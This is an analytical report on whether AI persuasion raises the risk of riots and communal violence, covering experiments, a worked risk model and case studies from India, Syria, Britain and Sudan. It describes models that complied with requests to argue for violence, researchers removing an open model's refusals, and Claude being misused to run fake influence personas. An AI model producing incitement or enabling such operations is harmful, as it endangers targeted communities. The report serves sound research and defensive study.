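Running the model accounted for only about a dollar of the $74, so cheaper AI would hardly lower the cost of persuading people this way. AI has made the persuader's time cheap. At the £12 an hour that Hackenburg and Wagner's team paid ordinary volunteers, a typical 14-minute conversation costs £2.80 in wages. A model can hold a conversation for about 5 cents, less than a fiftieth as much. That saving matters most to a group that already has an audience, as Myanmar's army does.

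These prices are for American adverts and opinions on domestic policy. At $74 per person, persuading a thousand people to support lower college fees would cost $74,000, but they would not have to act on that opinion. It would be a serious mistake to use the same figure for the cost of getting a thousand people to riot.

### Languages of poor and divided countries

Participants in the large experiments read and wrote English, so the results provide little evidence about persuasion in Amharic, Burmese or Tigrinya. Models have little text to learn from in languages like these, so they are likely to write them less naturally and to know less about local places and people. The gap in local knowledge may matter more, since models persuaded best in English when they had many specific claims to make. A message that gets the name of a village or clan wrong can also show the reader that an outsider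 wrote it.

The gap probably matters less in larger languages such as Hindi, Hausa and Swahili. A local organiser can correct a clumsy draft of a short message in a few minutes, which removes much of the disadvantage, but he can't do that for thousands of simultaneous conversations. Conversations also require people to have phones and mobile data, and to be able to read and type or have good voice software in their language.

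AI's advantage over human writers is therefore probably smallest in many of the places where communal violence is most likely. A direct test would have bilingual people discuss the same issue with a chatbot, half in English and half in their other language, and compare how much each group's views changed. Until someone runs that test, any forecast for Ethiopia or Myanmar that uses the British or American figures unchanged probably overstates how persuasive a chatbot would be there.

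### Whether models refuse to argue for harm

Commercial models almost never refuse to argue about policy. In Chen, Kalla and Le's experiments, every model in the first round agreed to try to persuade people. In the second round, which tested four models from late 2025, the researchers noted only one exception, a conversation with Claude.

AI models differ in whether they will argue for hurting people. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested whether models would try to persuade someone to support things that nearly everyone considers harmful, including violence, torture and human trafficking. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 4 Sonnet and a small version of Meta's Llama refused almost every time. GPT-4.1 always refused on trafficking but tried to persuade on more than 15 per cent of topics about physical violence. GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash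 complied on most kinds of harm.

Many of the models that refused to take part in a harmful act would still try to persuade somebody else to do it. This matters for incitement because people who incite riots seldom take part in them. The study measured only whether the models tried to persuade, not whether anyone found them convincing. Developers have released several generations of models since mid-2025, so the percentages are out of date, and newer versions of the models that complied may refuse.

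Even perfect refusals on commercial services would not stop everyone, because people can retrain an open model on their own computers. Dalmiere and colleagues did this for their research in two steps, neither of which required a large laboratory. They took a small open model from which other people had already removed most of the refusals and trained away the rest. They then trained it on persuasive writing, after which its persuasive effect on readers was 0.30 SD larger.

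Many dangerous messages would also get past a model's refusals. Jawar Mohammed's post did not call for violence, and the kidnapping rumours in India read as warnings. A rule that blocked every warning about strangers would block real ones too. So refusals are probably better at stopping open calls for killing than at stopping the rumours that have brought crowds into the street.

### Hostility and support for violence

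Few experiments have measured support for violence directly. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) did so in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, which tested whether a chatbot could calm people down. They studied 472 Americans in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and 1,042 in the days after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All of them believed that a conspiracy lay behind the event. Some discussed their theory with an AI instructed to weaken it, while others read a list of known facts or chatted about something else.

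The AI reduced belief by about 7 points out of 100, or 0.37 to 0.38 SD, compared with the unrelated chat. It also reduced belief more than the list of facts did, even after the attack on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman. But in the Kirk experiment, which also measured support for political violence, discussing the theory with the AI did not change that support. It averaged about 12 both for people who had discussed their theory and for those who had chatted about something else.

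Those scores were already close to the bottom of the scale, leaving little room for a decrease, so the result can't show that AI is unable to reduce support for violence among people who favour it. A few people, the ones who matter most, could also have had very high scores despite the low average. The experiment does show that a belief about a violent event can change by a third of a standard deviation without any visible change in support for violence.

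Other conversations have reduced hostility between political groups. In the main experiment of *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats spent ten minutes discussing environmental policy with a chatbot that played a Republican. Others debated with a chatbot whether cats or dogs are better, or played Space Invaders. All then rated their warmth towards Republicans, and the analysis included 679 people. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), chatbots played members of the participant's own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. Conversations that defied expectations, such as those with an opponent who agreed, reduced polarization.

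Hostility between Democrats and Republicans is mild compared with the fear between Christians and Muslims in Jos, where people had killed one another. The experiment with Democrats also included no Republicans and measured feelings right after the chat. Still, the two studies show that a short conversation with a machine can affect how people feel about a whole group, not only what they think about a policy.

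The same ability presumably works in the other direction. Hackenburg and Wagner's team cite earlier experiments in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy theories as well as to drop them. Ethics rules make it hard to test whether a chatbot can make people hate their neighbours, so published experiments will contain more evidence of calming than of inflaming. That imbalance is not evidence that AI mostly calms people. Calming conversations have the same problem with reach, because somebody already in a crowd is unlikely to stop and discuss the rumour with a chatbot.

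### From a changed opinion to an act

The relevance of these results to violence depends on how well a changed opinion predicts what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested this with real petitions on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The 14,779 British participants talked to an AI for about seven minutes. Some of the AIs were instructed to get participants to sign a petition. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website.

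In two experiments, the persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Presenting many facts changed opinions but was the least effective of eight approaches at getting signatures. Most of the research ranks models or methods by their effect on opinions, so it may not show which of them get people to act.

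The AI changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the cause, but the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Similarly, VKontakte raised hate crime only in cities where nationalism was already strong. If violence works the same way, the people to worry about are those who already hate or fear another group but have not yet acted. An experiment that reports only the average change in opinion could miss the danger among them. This pattern also suggests that personal data may be more useful for finding such people than for tailoring messages to them.

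The effect on violence is likely to be much smaller than the effect on petitions, though. Signing takes a minute and carries almost no risk. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people to earn money for the cause by clicking a screen up to 100 times, the conversation added only 2.3 clicks, and that effect was no longer statistically significant once they left out one of the eight petitions. The conversation also raised the average donation from a small bonus by just 8 pence. If a little tedium reduces the effect this much, the risk of injury or prison should reduce it far more. The participants were also alone with a screen, so the experiments did not test the pressure from friends and relatives that drew men into killing in Rwanda.

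Opinions about policy are also a poor guide to violence. Better arguments may persuade a man that the minimum wage should rise, but in Kaduna or Jos he might join a fight because he believed that attackers were on their way, whatever he thought about religion or land. An experiment on that kind of belief would test whether people accept a report about an event, who they would have to hear it from, and what they would do in the next hour. Persuasive effects fade over a month, which weakens AI as a tool for winning elections but would hardly matter here.

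The policy experiments can show whether a conversation persuades better than a leaflet or whether personal data helps, but they cannot show how many people would hurt someone. Experiments could come closer to measuring violence by recording acts that precede it, such as forwarding an unchecked rumour about another group or agreeing to join a neighbourhood patrol, among people who already distrust the other group in a town that has had riots. Researchers could do this ethically by testing messages meant to calm people and counting how many fewer people forwarded the rumour.

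## A worked estimate of the added risk of violence

Nobody has measured how many people attack someone because of an AI's message, so any estimate of the added risk rests on guesses. The illustrative calculation below lists each guess so that readers can change any they disagree with and redo the arithmetic. It is not a forecast for any real town.

### A town of 100,000 adults

Imagine a town of 100,000 adults who differ in how readily they would join an attack on another group. Suppose this readiness follows a bell curve, and only people more than 3.5 standard deviations (SD) above the average would act. That is about 23 people.

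Now suppose AI messages raise readiness. The two effect sizes come from the American experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 SD and one open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD. The number of people who would act is then

N × [(1 − r) × Q(c) + r × Q(c − d)]

where N is the number of adults, r the share the messages reach, c the cut-off, d the shift in SD, and Q(x) the share of a bell curve more than x SD above the average. In a spreadsheet, Q(x) is 1-NORM.S.DIST(x,TRUE).

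| What the messages do | Ready people, cut-off 3.5 SD | Ready people, cut-off 3 SD |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23 | 135 |
| Shift everyone by 0.034 SD | 26 | 151 |
| Shift everyone by 0.36 SD | 84 | 415 |
| Shift 1 person in 100 by 0.36 SD | 24 | 138 |

A small shift in the average has a proportionally larger effect at the extremes. On a normal curve, moving everyone up by 0.36 SD raises the share of people above the old average from 50 to 64 per cent, but it multiplies the number beyond 3.5 SD by 3.6. This is because, of every 100,000 people, 23 are already beyond 3.5 SD and another 61 are within 0.36 SD below it.

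The margins of error in the experiment give a range of 23 to 30 people for the weak effect and 70 to 101 for the strong one. The guess about the cut-off matters more, because lowering it from 3.5 to 3 SD multiplies the number of ready people by almost six before anyone sends a message.

Circumstances can lower the cut-off much further. McDoom estimates that one in five Hutu men took part in the Rwandan genocide, which corresponds to a cut-off of 0.84 SD. If the cut-off was 3.5 SD in peacetime, the events of 1994 lowered it by about seven times as much as the strong conversation moves opinions.

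### Strength and reach

A weak effect on everyone adds three people to the original 23, while a strong conversation with 1 person in 100 adds less than one. Strong conversations would have to reach about 5 per cent of adults to add three.

Doubling the strength of a conversation adds more people than doubling its reach. If the open conversation moved everyone by 0.72 SD instead of 0.36, it would add 249 people instead of 61. But reach varies over a much wider range than strength. In a pilot test, Velez and colleagues found that one conversation with Claude Sonnet 5 moved paid volunteers by about 0.82 SD, a little over twice the effect in the main experiment. With a conversation that strong, there would be 368 ready people if it reached everybody, but only 27 if it reached 1 in 100.

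One in 100 is probably a high estimate for a chatbot that people have to choose to talk to. When Chen, Kalla and colleagues advertised a paid conversation on Meta's platforms, about 1 in 113 of the people who saw the advert wrote at least two messages. A forwarded rumour can reach most of a town, but it is short and can't respond to the reader, so it probably affects each person less than a chatbot does.

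The formula also assumes that the people reached are a random sample. If a sender could hold his 1,000 conversations with the 1,000 most ready adults, he would get 84 ready people, the same as if he had reached the whole town, because everyone near the line would be among them. If he could only limit those conversations to people in the most ready tenth, he would add about six. Nobody can rank a town this way, but people who join a vigilante group have already partly sorted themselves. Choosing whom to reach could therefore matter far more than tailoring the messages.

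### Assumptions that could break the sum

Each row of the next table changes one assumption. In every row, the town starts with 23 ready people and everyone has a strong conversation.

| Changed assumption | Ready people afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 84 |
| A tenth of the effect on opinion carries over to readiness | 27 |
| People near the line move half as far as the average person | 45 |
| People near the line move twice as far as the average person | 272 |
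| The curve has fatter ends | 26 |
| Half the town has an equally strong calming conversation instead | 45 |

The assumption that effects on opinion carry over to violence has the weakest support. When Costello and colleagues used a chatbot to weaken belief in a conspiracy behind the murder of Charlie Kirk, support for political violence did not change, though it was already near the bottom of the scale.

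Wintemute, Robinson and colleagues (2026) provide another check in *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025*, part of a yearly survey, which questioned more than 8,000 American adults. Between 2024 and 2025, the share who thought violence was usually or always justified for at least one of 20 political aims rose from 32.3 to 35.6 per cent. If attitudes follow a bell curve, that is a shift of about 0.09 SD. An equal shift in willingness to kill would have raised the share very or completely willing to kill for a political aim from 2.0 to about 2.5 per cent. The share in 2025 was 1.8 per cent (margin of error 1.5 to 2.3), so approval of violence grew without an increase in the share who said they would kill. Willingness to use violence as part of a group did rise slightly, so approval of violence and willingness to use it are not wholly separate.

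The estimate could also be too low. In Hackenburg and colleagues' second petition experiment, talking to an AI raised support for the petition by only about 0.15 SD but raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points. If opinions follow a bell curve, a 0.15 SD shift moves at most 6 people in 100 past any given threshold, so the conversation must have done something besides changing opinions, perhaps by asking people directly to do something easy. Joining an attack is difficult and dangerous, so much of this extra effect probably doesn't carry over to violence, but nobody has measured how much does.

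The evidence is mixed on whether people with extreme views change their minds as much as others. Velez and colleagues found that the open conversation had, if anything, a smaller effect on people with stronger views, though this depended on how they calculated it. Costello and colleagues found that their chatbot worked somewhat better on the firmest believers after Kirk's murder, but found no such difference after the attempt on Donald Trump's life.

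Neither experiment had many people at the far end of the distribution. The open-conversation test had 1,406 participants, and on a bell curve only about one of them would be more than 3.14 SD above the average. Researchers would need about 163,000 participants to include 100 from the band just below the line, between 3.14 and 3.5 SD.

Studies of whole populations suggest that messaging may have more effect on people who are already hostile. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) found that Nazi radio worked best where antisemitism was historically high. In Russia, Bursztyn and colleagues estimated that a 10 per cent increase in the use of VKontakte, a social network, raised hate crime by 21.7 per cent in the most nationalist cities but did not raise it in the least nationalist ones. Part of that difference may come from hostile people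 finding one another online, which would increase attacks even if nobody's views changed.

The assumption that everyone shifts by the same amount also fails for easily measured traits such as weight. *Change in the Body Mass Index Distribution for Women*, which used surveys from 37 low- and middle-income countries, found that as average weight rose, thin women changed little while heavy women gained a lot. Estimating the number of very heavy women from the average alone would have given too low a figure.

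The bell curve's thin ends are also a guess. Some traits have fatter ends, with more people very far from the average. The table uses one such curve, a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to have an SD of 1. For the town to start with 23 ready people, the line has to be 9.7 SD above the average. The curve falls slowly out there, so few people are just below the line and even the strong conversation adds only three. If the line stays at 3.5 SD, the town starts with 450 ready people instead of 23, and messages raise that to 610. That is an increase of about a third, whereas under the bell curve messages multiply the number by 3.6.

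Existing surveys can't settle which shape is right. In the data that Wintemute and colleagues collected, about 94 per cent of people either said they were not willing to kill or had already rejected violence for every aim on the list. Their answers don't measure how close any of them is to becoming willing to kill.

Opposing messages could undo the effect, but only if they reach the same people. If half the town has the inciting conversation and the other half has a calming one of equal strength, the average doesn't change, but the number of ready people nearly doubles. This is because calming conversations can remove at most the 23 people already over the threshold, while inciting ones can push over some of the larger number just below it.

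Calming messages would also have to work before the facts are clear. Costello and colleagues found that when almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, the AI argued less from evidence and more often urged people to wait for it, which still reduced belief in a plot. Two months later, after a second attempt on Trump, the people it had talked to had about half the odds of believing that the truth would be hidden from most people. A similar follow-up to the conversations about Kirk's murder found no effect on beliefs about a later church shooting, so one calming conversation may not protect people against the next rumour.

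### Gathering a crowd

The sum counts people who would act, but most communal violence needs a crowd. Suppose that on a given evening each ready person has a one-in-four chance of turning out, independently of the others, and an attack takes at least ten people. The chance of a crowd is about 4 per cent in the original town and 9 per cent after the weak shift, so three extra ready people more than double the risk. After the strong shift, a crowd is nearly certain. If an attack takes 50 people instead, the chance is practically zero in all three cases, so the messages make no difference.

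People go out with their friends, so very large and very small turnouts would both be more common than this calculation implies. Turnout also depends on whether somebody goes first, not just on how many people are ready. Macy and Evtushenko describe a group in which everyone would join as soon as one other person did. Without an instigator, such a group may do nothing.

Participants can also recruit others. Yanagizawa-Drott estimated that for every militia member hate radio drew in directly in Rwanda, nearly three more joined because of contact between villages. At that ratio, the three people added by the weak shift would become about 11. The ratio comes from militias operating during a genocide, so it is probably much too high for a town where nobody is organising the violence.

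### The police response

The police can cancel or multiply the effect of the messages. Suppose they normally break up half of all gatherings before anyone is hurt. The chance of an attack on a given evening is then about 2 per cent in the original town and 4.5 per cent after the weak shift. If the messages are public and alert the police, who then break up four-fifths of gatherings, the risk after the shift falls to 1.8 per cent, slightly lower than before the campaign.

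If politicians who expect to gain from a riot hold the police back, every gathering goes ahead and the risk rises to 9 per cent. Without the messages it would rise to 4 per cent, so the campaign and the order to the police each roughly double the risk. An observer who compared only the start and the end would see the risk more than quadruple, and might blame the messages for the whole increase.

### Measurements that would replace the guesses

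Records of past riots could replace the guess about the cut-off. If researchers counted how many people took part in riots in towns of known size, and included towns where a rumour spread but nobody attacked, they could work out what share of adults act under different conditions. Direct survey questions are a poor substitute because far more Americans say they are willing to kill for a political aim than ever do so. The 1.8 per cent who say they are very or completely willing would amount to 1,800 people in the imaginary town, nearly 80 times the 23 it starts with.

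Surveys can also miss hostility that people hide. Bursztyn and colleagues used a list experiment, which asks people only how many statements on a list they agree with. A random half get a list with one extra, hostile statement, and the difference between the two groups' average counts gives the share who agree with it. Measured this way, 10 per cent more use of VKontakte raised the share of Russians who felt annoyance or dislike toward some ethnic groups by 9.5 per cent. Answers to a direct question showed no clear change.

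To learn how much messages affect people who are already close to violence, researchers would have to identify such people before the experiment. In the sample that Wintemute and colleagues surveyed, 117 people said they were very or completely willing to kill. At that rate, researchers would have to screen about 70,000 adults to find 1,000 such people. They could then ethically test calming messages on this group, but the results would show only how far messages move people away from violence.

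Platforms have the best data on reach, since they can count how many adults in a town received a given message and check whether it came from someone they knew. Police logs could supply the rest of the data if they recorded gatherings that broke up peacefully as well as those that ended in violence.

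## AI-made content in riots and civil wars so far

Police, fact-checkers and researchers have found AI-made images, videos or voices circulating around riots in India and Britain, sectarian fighting in Syria and the civil war in Sudan. Judging whether such an item contributed to the violence requires knowing whether AI made it, whether the sender aimed it at particular people, whether it circulated before the violence, and whether the violence would have happened anyway.

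The kidnapping videos behind India's WhatsApp lynchings were ordinary clips with a false story attached, but people often call any fake a deepfake. Fighting can produce rumours as well as result from them, yet people often assume that a rumour found near a massacre helped cause it.

The hardest question is whether the violence would have happened anyway. Suppose 6 in 10 disputed demolitions lead to clashes when no AI content circulates, and 8 in 10 otherwise similar ones do when it circulates. Then 6 of every 8 clashes with AI content would have happened without it. Nobody can estimate those rates from a single riot, so any conclusion about one riot is a judgement about what else was driving people towards violence.

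### Ujjain, September 2026

Ujjain, a city in central India, will host the Simhastha, a huge Hindu festival, in 2028. The authorities wanted to remove part of an old mosque, the Shahi Masjid, to widen a road for the festival, and the state's High Court allowed this in September 2026. Muslim residents began protesting on Saturday 26 September. On Sunday night, the mosque committee agreed to do the removal itself. The protesters then went home and the authorities withdrew their excavators, according to The New Indian Express' *Ujjain on edge after stone-pelting on cops over mosque removal drive* (2026).

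Violence soon broke out despite the agreement. On Monday morning, the city's qazi, a senior Muslim cleric, released a video accepting the road-widening and asking people to stay at home. The committee started work with hammers. Nai Dunia (2026), a Hindi newspaper, reports that soon afterwards women pushed aside the barricades, people chanted slogans and some threw stones. The New Indian Express reports instead that police tried to disperse men gathered about 100 metres from the mosque, and youths in the lanes then threw stones. Police used tear gas and charged the crowd with canes.

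Mehta (2026) reported in *Ujjain Tense After Mosque Demolition Drive* that six police officers were hurt. These accounts give no figure for injured protesters and mention no deaths. Nai Dunia reported that by 1 October police had named 34 suspects, arrested 24 of them and had more than 100 Instagram and Facebook accounts and pages blocked.

The claim that AI helped to start the clash comes from the police. Jagran (2026), another Hindi newspaper, reports them saying that AI-made pictures and videos had circulated alongside false posts claiming that the authorities would demolish the whole mosque. Some posts compared the demolition to the destruction of the Babri Masjid, a mosque that a Hindu crowd tore down in Ayodhya in 1992. Neither newspaper describes a forensic test of the images, and on 1 October the police were still trying to find out who had made the inciting material. The police also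 had a reason to stress AI and outside agitators, since both draw attention away from how officials handled the demolition.

Nai Dunia's *उज्जैन में अफवाहों से फैला उपद्रव* (2026) gives more detail from the police, who link fabricated AI videos to the accounts of two men. The appeals to come to the mosque, one of them for two in the morning, came separately, from posts and videos in which people simply asked others to turn up. Those appeals needed no AI, and they are the part of the campaign most likely to have brought people into the street.

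Anyone could watch the posts. They were aimed at Muslims in Ujjain only in that they were about a mosque there. Some went up before the clash, but the protests had already begun. The police also say that people were gathering at the mosque from Sunday night, which fits poorly with the report that protesters went home. They say the crowd grew after about 8 a.m. as news of the demolition spread, and that news was true.

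Opponents could also be angry without believing a false claim. Mohsin Ali Khan leads AIMIM, a party that campaigns for Muslims, in Madhya Pradesh, the state that includes Ujjain. He came to the city to protest and objected to the agreement itself, accusing unnamed people of bargaining the mosque away to protect their businesses. Accounts also differed on the size of the demolished part. Officials told Mehta it was about 9 feet by 4, or 36 square feet, while *Ujjain Shahi Masjid Minar Removal* (Batta, 2026) put it at 160 square feet, including a minaret and a prayer room. If residents heard figures this far apart, they would have found a picture of a much larger demolition easier to believe.

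The AI videos may have made the crowd larger or angrier, but a clash was likely without them. During the actual demolition, part of the 120-foot minaret fell and damaged the mosque, in what the district's chief official called an accident. No new clash seems to have followed, and police had already closed off the surrounding streets. The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) reported that Arif Masood, an opposition legislator, demanded an impartial inquiry into the collapse, questioned the police action and said officers should make arrests only on the basis of CCTV footage.

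The crowd in Ujjain fought the police, and the reports describe no attacks on Hindu residents. That makes the clash closer to a violent protest than to one community killing another.

### Syria, 2025

The Druze are a religious minority of about 700,000 people in Syria. Late on 27 April 2025, a recording of a man insulting the Prophet Muhammad began to spread. Posts attributed it to a Druze cleric, Marwan Kiwan, who denied in a video that the voice was his. Armed men then came to a checkpoint at Jaramana, a largely Druze town outside Damascus, and argued with the guards about the clip, according to New Lines Magazine's *Syria's Druze Are Wary in the Wake of Attacks*. The argument turned into fighting that killed at least 10 people, PBS News reported in *At least 10 killed in Syria after clashes sparked by audio clip* (2025). Within days, the fighting had spread to other Druze areas and killed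 more than 80 people, according to DW's *Latest deadly violence in Syria* (2025).

The reporting does not show that AI made the recording that set off the clashes near Damascus, so it does not support calling them the first massacre triggered by a deepfake. According to EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency, the interior ministry's preliminary finding was that Kiwan was not the speaker. The recording could be a cloned voice, a human impersonation, or a genuine recording of somebody else under the wrong name. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Fake Audio Sparks Deadly Sectarian Clashes Near Damascus* calls the audio fake but does not say how it was made.

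The recording clearly came before the killing, and there is good evidence that it mattered. Aymenn Jawad al-Tamimi, a researcher who knows Kiwan, wrote that it led to calls to mobilise in defence of the Prophet and to hostility towards the Druze in general. The recording spread openly on social media and didn't have to be tailored to particular people, because an insult to the Prophet would anger a great many Sunni Muslims.

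It is less clear how much the violence depended on the recording. EUAA describes an earlier clash at a Jaramana checkpoint that killed one person and injured nine. Residents complained of sectarian incitement before the killings. A senior Druze source in the town told Rudaw, a Kurdish broadcaster, that the attackers had used the recording as a pretext. Syria's new government, formed by Islamist rebels after they overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, did not fully control the country's armed men. Another clash in Jaramana was therefore likely even without the recording. The recording probably explains why the clash came that week, and perhaps why it drew in so many more people than the earlier one.

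Kiwan promptly and publicly said that the recording was false, but the armed men came anyway. Better detection of AI voices would have added little to his denial. Still, voice cloning makes such forgeries much easier to produce, whoever made this one.

In July 2025, much heavier fighting broke out around Suwayda, in southern Syria, between Druze militias, Bedouin tribesmen and forces allied to the state. In *How violence in southern Syria fuelled anti-Druze hate and online misinformation*, a study for the research group ISD, Yassin and Fiennes (2025) found AI-generated material circulating alongside real footage with a false context. They report that some misinformation directly caused violent incidents, but their main finding is that the fighting drove the spread of hatred online.

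The best-documented items from Suwayda did not require AI. *A Network of Interconnected Channels Fuels the Conflict in As-Suwayda* (2026), from the Syrian media-freedom group SCM, reports that a video with a caption accusing Druze fighters of torturing a Bedouin prisoner spread across 22 Telegram channels, and that analysis showed it was misleading. Syrians for Truth and Justice (2026), a human rights organisation, traced how stories about Bedouin victims grew into a call for tribes to mobilise as a group, and looked for signs that accounts had coordinated to amplify it. Such stories can be persuasive because some of the victims are real.

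AI-made videos of Israeli air strikes on Damascus also spread on TikTok that month, after real Israeli strikes on the city. EBU Spotlight's *Wave of AI videos falsely depict Israeli airstrikes in Syria* (2025) exposed one video by comparing the ministry building in it with real footage, which showed that the façade in the video does not exist. Checks like this take time and require a reliable picture of the place, which is easier to find for a ministry than for a village.

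Social media platforms gave Syrian fact-checkers little help. Verify's *The Flood of Disinformation in Syria After the Regime's Fall* (2025) criticises Meta for often removing individual posts while leaving whole networks running, and describes Telegram as the largest source of false stories. People had little to check rumours against because the old state media had collapsed and the new government had no official channels at first.

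### Britain's riots of 2024

On 29 July 2024, a teenager stabbed three girls to death at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. Social media posts soon gave him a false, Muslim-sounding name and claimed he was an asylum seeker who had arrived by boat. He was born in Cardiff. ISD counted more than 30,000 mentions of the false name on X by the following afternoon. That evening, a crowd attacked the police outside Southport's mosque, and over the next week rioters in many towns attacked mosques, shops and hotels housing asylum seekers. Police arrested more than a thousand people.

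A popular anti-immigration account posted an AI image on X of men in Muslim dress outside Parliament with a crying child in a Union Jack T-shirt, and hundreds of thousands of people saw it. Other accounts used AI pictures to advertise protests. The accusation that set off the riots was a few words of false text that anyone could have typed, and did not come from these images.

In Britain, unlike in Ujjain, the crowds did attack people because of their religion or origin. The order of events also makes AI a weak explanation. The false name was spreading within hours of the stabbings, and the AI images mostly gave people who were already angry something to share. The images may have helped to keep the riots going for a week, but riots also spread as people copy what they see on the news. To separate these two effects, researchers could compare towns where far-right groups shared AI posters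 with similar towns where they advertised protests in plain text.

### Sudan's cloned voices

Sudan's army, led by General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group led by Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, since April 2023. Both sides had years of practice in online propaganda and have since used AI, according to Small Wars Journal's *Violent Non-State Actors and Generative AI in Warfare* (2026), a secondary account by a US Army doctor.

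Much of the early material used cloned voices, in which software imitates a real person's speech. In 2023, a TikTok channel released supposedly leaked recordings of Omar al-Bashir, the president whom the army had removed in 2019, criticising al-Burhan. The article attributes them to a source associated with the RSF. It says that some of al-Bashir's supporters stopped backing the army, but not how many, or how anyone knows that the recordings were the reason. Another clip imitated the American ambassador describing a plan to make Sudan more secular. In March 2024, a fake recording of al-Burhan ordering the killing of civilians drew more than 230,000 views, and several politicians shared it.

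The army's side caught up in its use of AI-made content. After the RSF captured El Fasher in October 2025 and killed an estimated 60,000 civilians, AI-made videos appeared showing invented scenes of the massacre, with weeping women and families cowering before gunmen. The killers can point to such fakes to discredit genuine footage. The army had already tried something similar against the RSF, claiming that Dagalo was dead and that every recording of him was AI-generated.

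A pro-army group also circulated fabricated recordings of tribal leaders from Darfur, in western Sudan, declaring support for the RSF. These recordings come closest to inciting communal violence because they could lead listeners to treat a whole tribe as an enemy. The article says they inflamed ethnic tensions but does not connect them to any particular attack.

The war's causes predate this content. Two generals with rival armies fell out over power, and paid soldiers and paramilitaries with commanders and drones have done most of the killing. The RSF had besieged El Fasher for 500 days before it took the city. AI videos made after the massacre there cannot have caused it, though they could encourage revenge.

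The audience within Sudan was also limited. Only 28.7 per cent of Sudanese, about 14 million people, had internet access at the start of 2024. The most popular of the AI videos, which showed begging children, had nearly 40 million views on TikTok, so much of its audience was probably abroad. The RSF also posts mostly in English. Rumours do spread from phones to people who are offline, and Small Wars Journal argues that both sides design propaganda to spread that way, but it gives no estimate of how much violence resulted.

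### Company threat reports and advert tests

AI companies can detect some influence operations that fact-checkers cannot, because they can see the accounts used to write the messages. OpenAI's threat report of June 2025 described a probably Chinese operation that wrote posts on both sides of divisive arguments in American politics, and an Iranian one whose posts supported Scottish independence and Irish reunification. Both operations tried to widen existing divisions. Ben Nimmo, who led the investigations, said at the time that AI had not generally brought such operations more engagement.

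Anthropic reported in April 2025 that a firm selling influence campaigns had used its model, Claude, to run more than 100 invented people on Facebook and X. The firm used Claude to write their comments and to select which posts each of them should like, share or answer. This is much closer to AI-targeted messaging than the cases in Ujjain and Sudan, because the software chose whom to address. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but none of their content went viral, and they mostly promoted moderate political positions for paying clients in several countries. A client who wanted a riot could use the same method, though invented strangers would lack the trust that made forwarded rumours in India dangerous.

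Meta's report on the first months of 2025 described a network run from China that posted in Burmese from fake accounts, criticising the resistance in Myanmar's ongoing civil war and supporting the military government. Some of the accounts had profile pictures that were probably AI-generated. AI helped disguise who was posting, but people may have written the posts.

Governments also aim such campaigns at people in other countries. Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026) refers to an Israeli-backed campaign that used AI-generated videos to encourage Iranians to overthrow their government. Encouraging revolt is a more direct aim than stirring up argument, but the finding does not show whether anyone acted on the videos.

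Threat reports can't show how common such operations are, because companies publish only the cases they detect and choose to describe. A group running an open model on its own computers would not appear in an AI company's records. Engagement is also a poor measure of danger, since the violence in Jaramana required only enough armed men to attack a checkpoint.

Advertisers can reach chosen people without having followers, and campaigners have tested whether platforms would block adverts that incite hatred or violence. In May 2024, during India's election, the campaign group Ekō and India Civil Watch International submitted 22 adverts to Meta in five languages. The adverts combined hateful or violent text, much of it about Muslims, with AI-manipulated images. Meta approved 14, and the researchers withdrew them before anyone could see them. Before Germany's election in February 2025, Ekō submitted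 ten adverts with violent messages against Muslims and Jews, illustrated with AI images. X approved all ten and Meta approved five.

These results show that inciting adverts can pass review, but not that AI helped them. Facebook had already approved all 12 adverts about Ethiopia that Global Witness submitted in 2022, and those repeated posts that people had written. Submitting an advert with AI images and a version with ordinary photographs to the same platform in the same week would test whether the images make a difference. Approval is also weak evidence of how many people an advert would influence.

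### Fabricated evidence and personal messages

| Case | Did AI make it? | Who was it aimed at? | Did it come first? | Violence without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ujjain, 2026 | Partly, according to police | The public, about a local mosque | After protests began, before the clash | Likely |
| Jaramana, 2025 | Unknown | The public | Yes, by about a day | Likely at some point, perhaps smaller |
| Suwayda, 2025 | Some of it | The public and Telegram followers | Mostly during the fighting | Very likely |
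| Britain, 2024 | Some images, not the false name | The public | The name did, the images mostly did not | Very likely without the images |
| Sudan, since 2023 | Yes, many items | The public, including abroad | Mostly after the war began | Almost certain |

There is no evidence in any of these cases that AI wrote a message for a particular person who then took part in violence. The documented items are fabricated evidence of events such as a demolition, an insult, an order to kill or a burning building, and they spread as widely as possible.

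In 2024, the human-rights group WITNESS similarly found that miscaptioned and crudely edited media were still the main way to spread falsehoods at scale (Iyer 2024, *Assessing AI and the Future of Armed Conflict*). WITNESS also expected personalized, automated propaganda to increase within two to three years. Two years later, there is little sign of this in the riots and wars above, although the personas Anthropic found show that somebody has built the tools.

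One reason may be that fabricated evidence provokes violence more effectively than targeted messages. WITNESS noted that people tend to accept fakes that match what they already believe, so one video can persuade a whole community without being tailored to each viewer. A public video also lets people know what their neighbours have seen, as hate radio in Rwanda let people know what their neighbours had heard.

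The other explanation is that nobody has looked in the right place. Fact-checkers monitor public channels, where a chatbot's private conversation with someone who later riots would leave no trace. If 1,000 people in a town had such conversations and five of them joined a riot, researchers studying public posts would record no AI involvement. The evidence would be on the rioters' phones or in the chatbot company's records.

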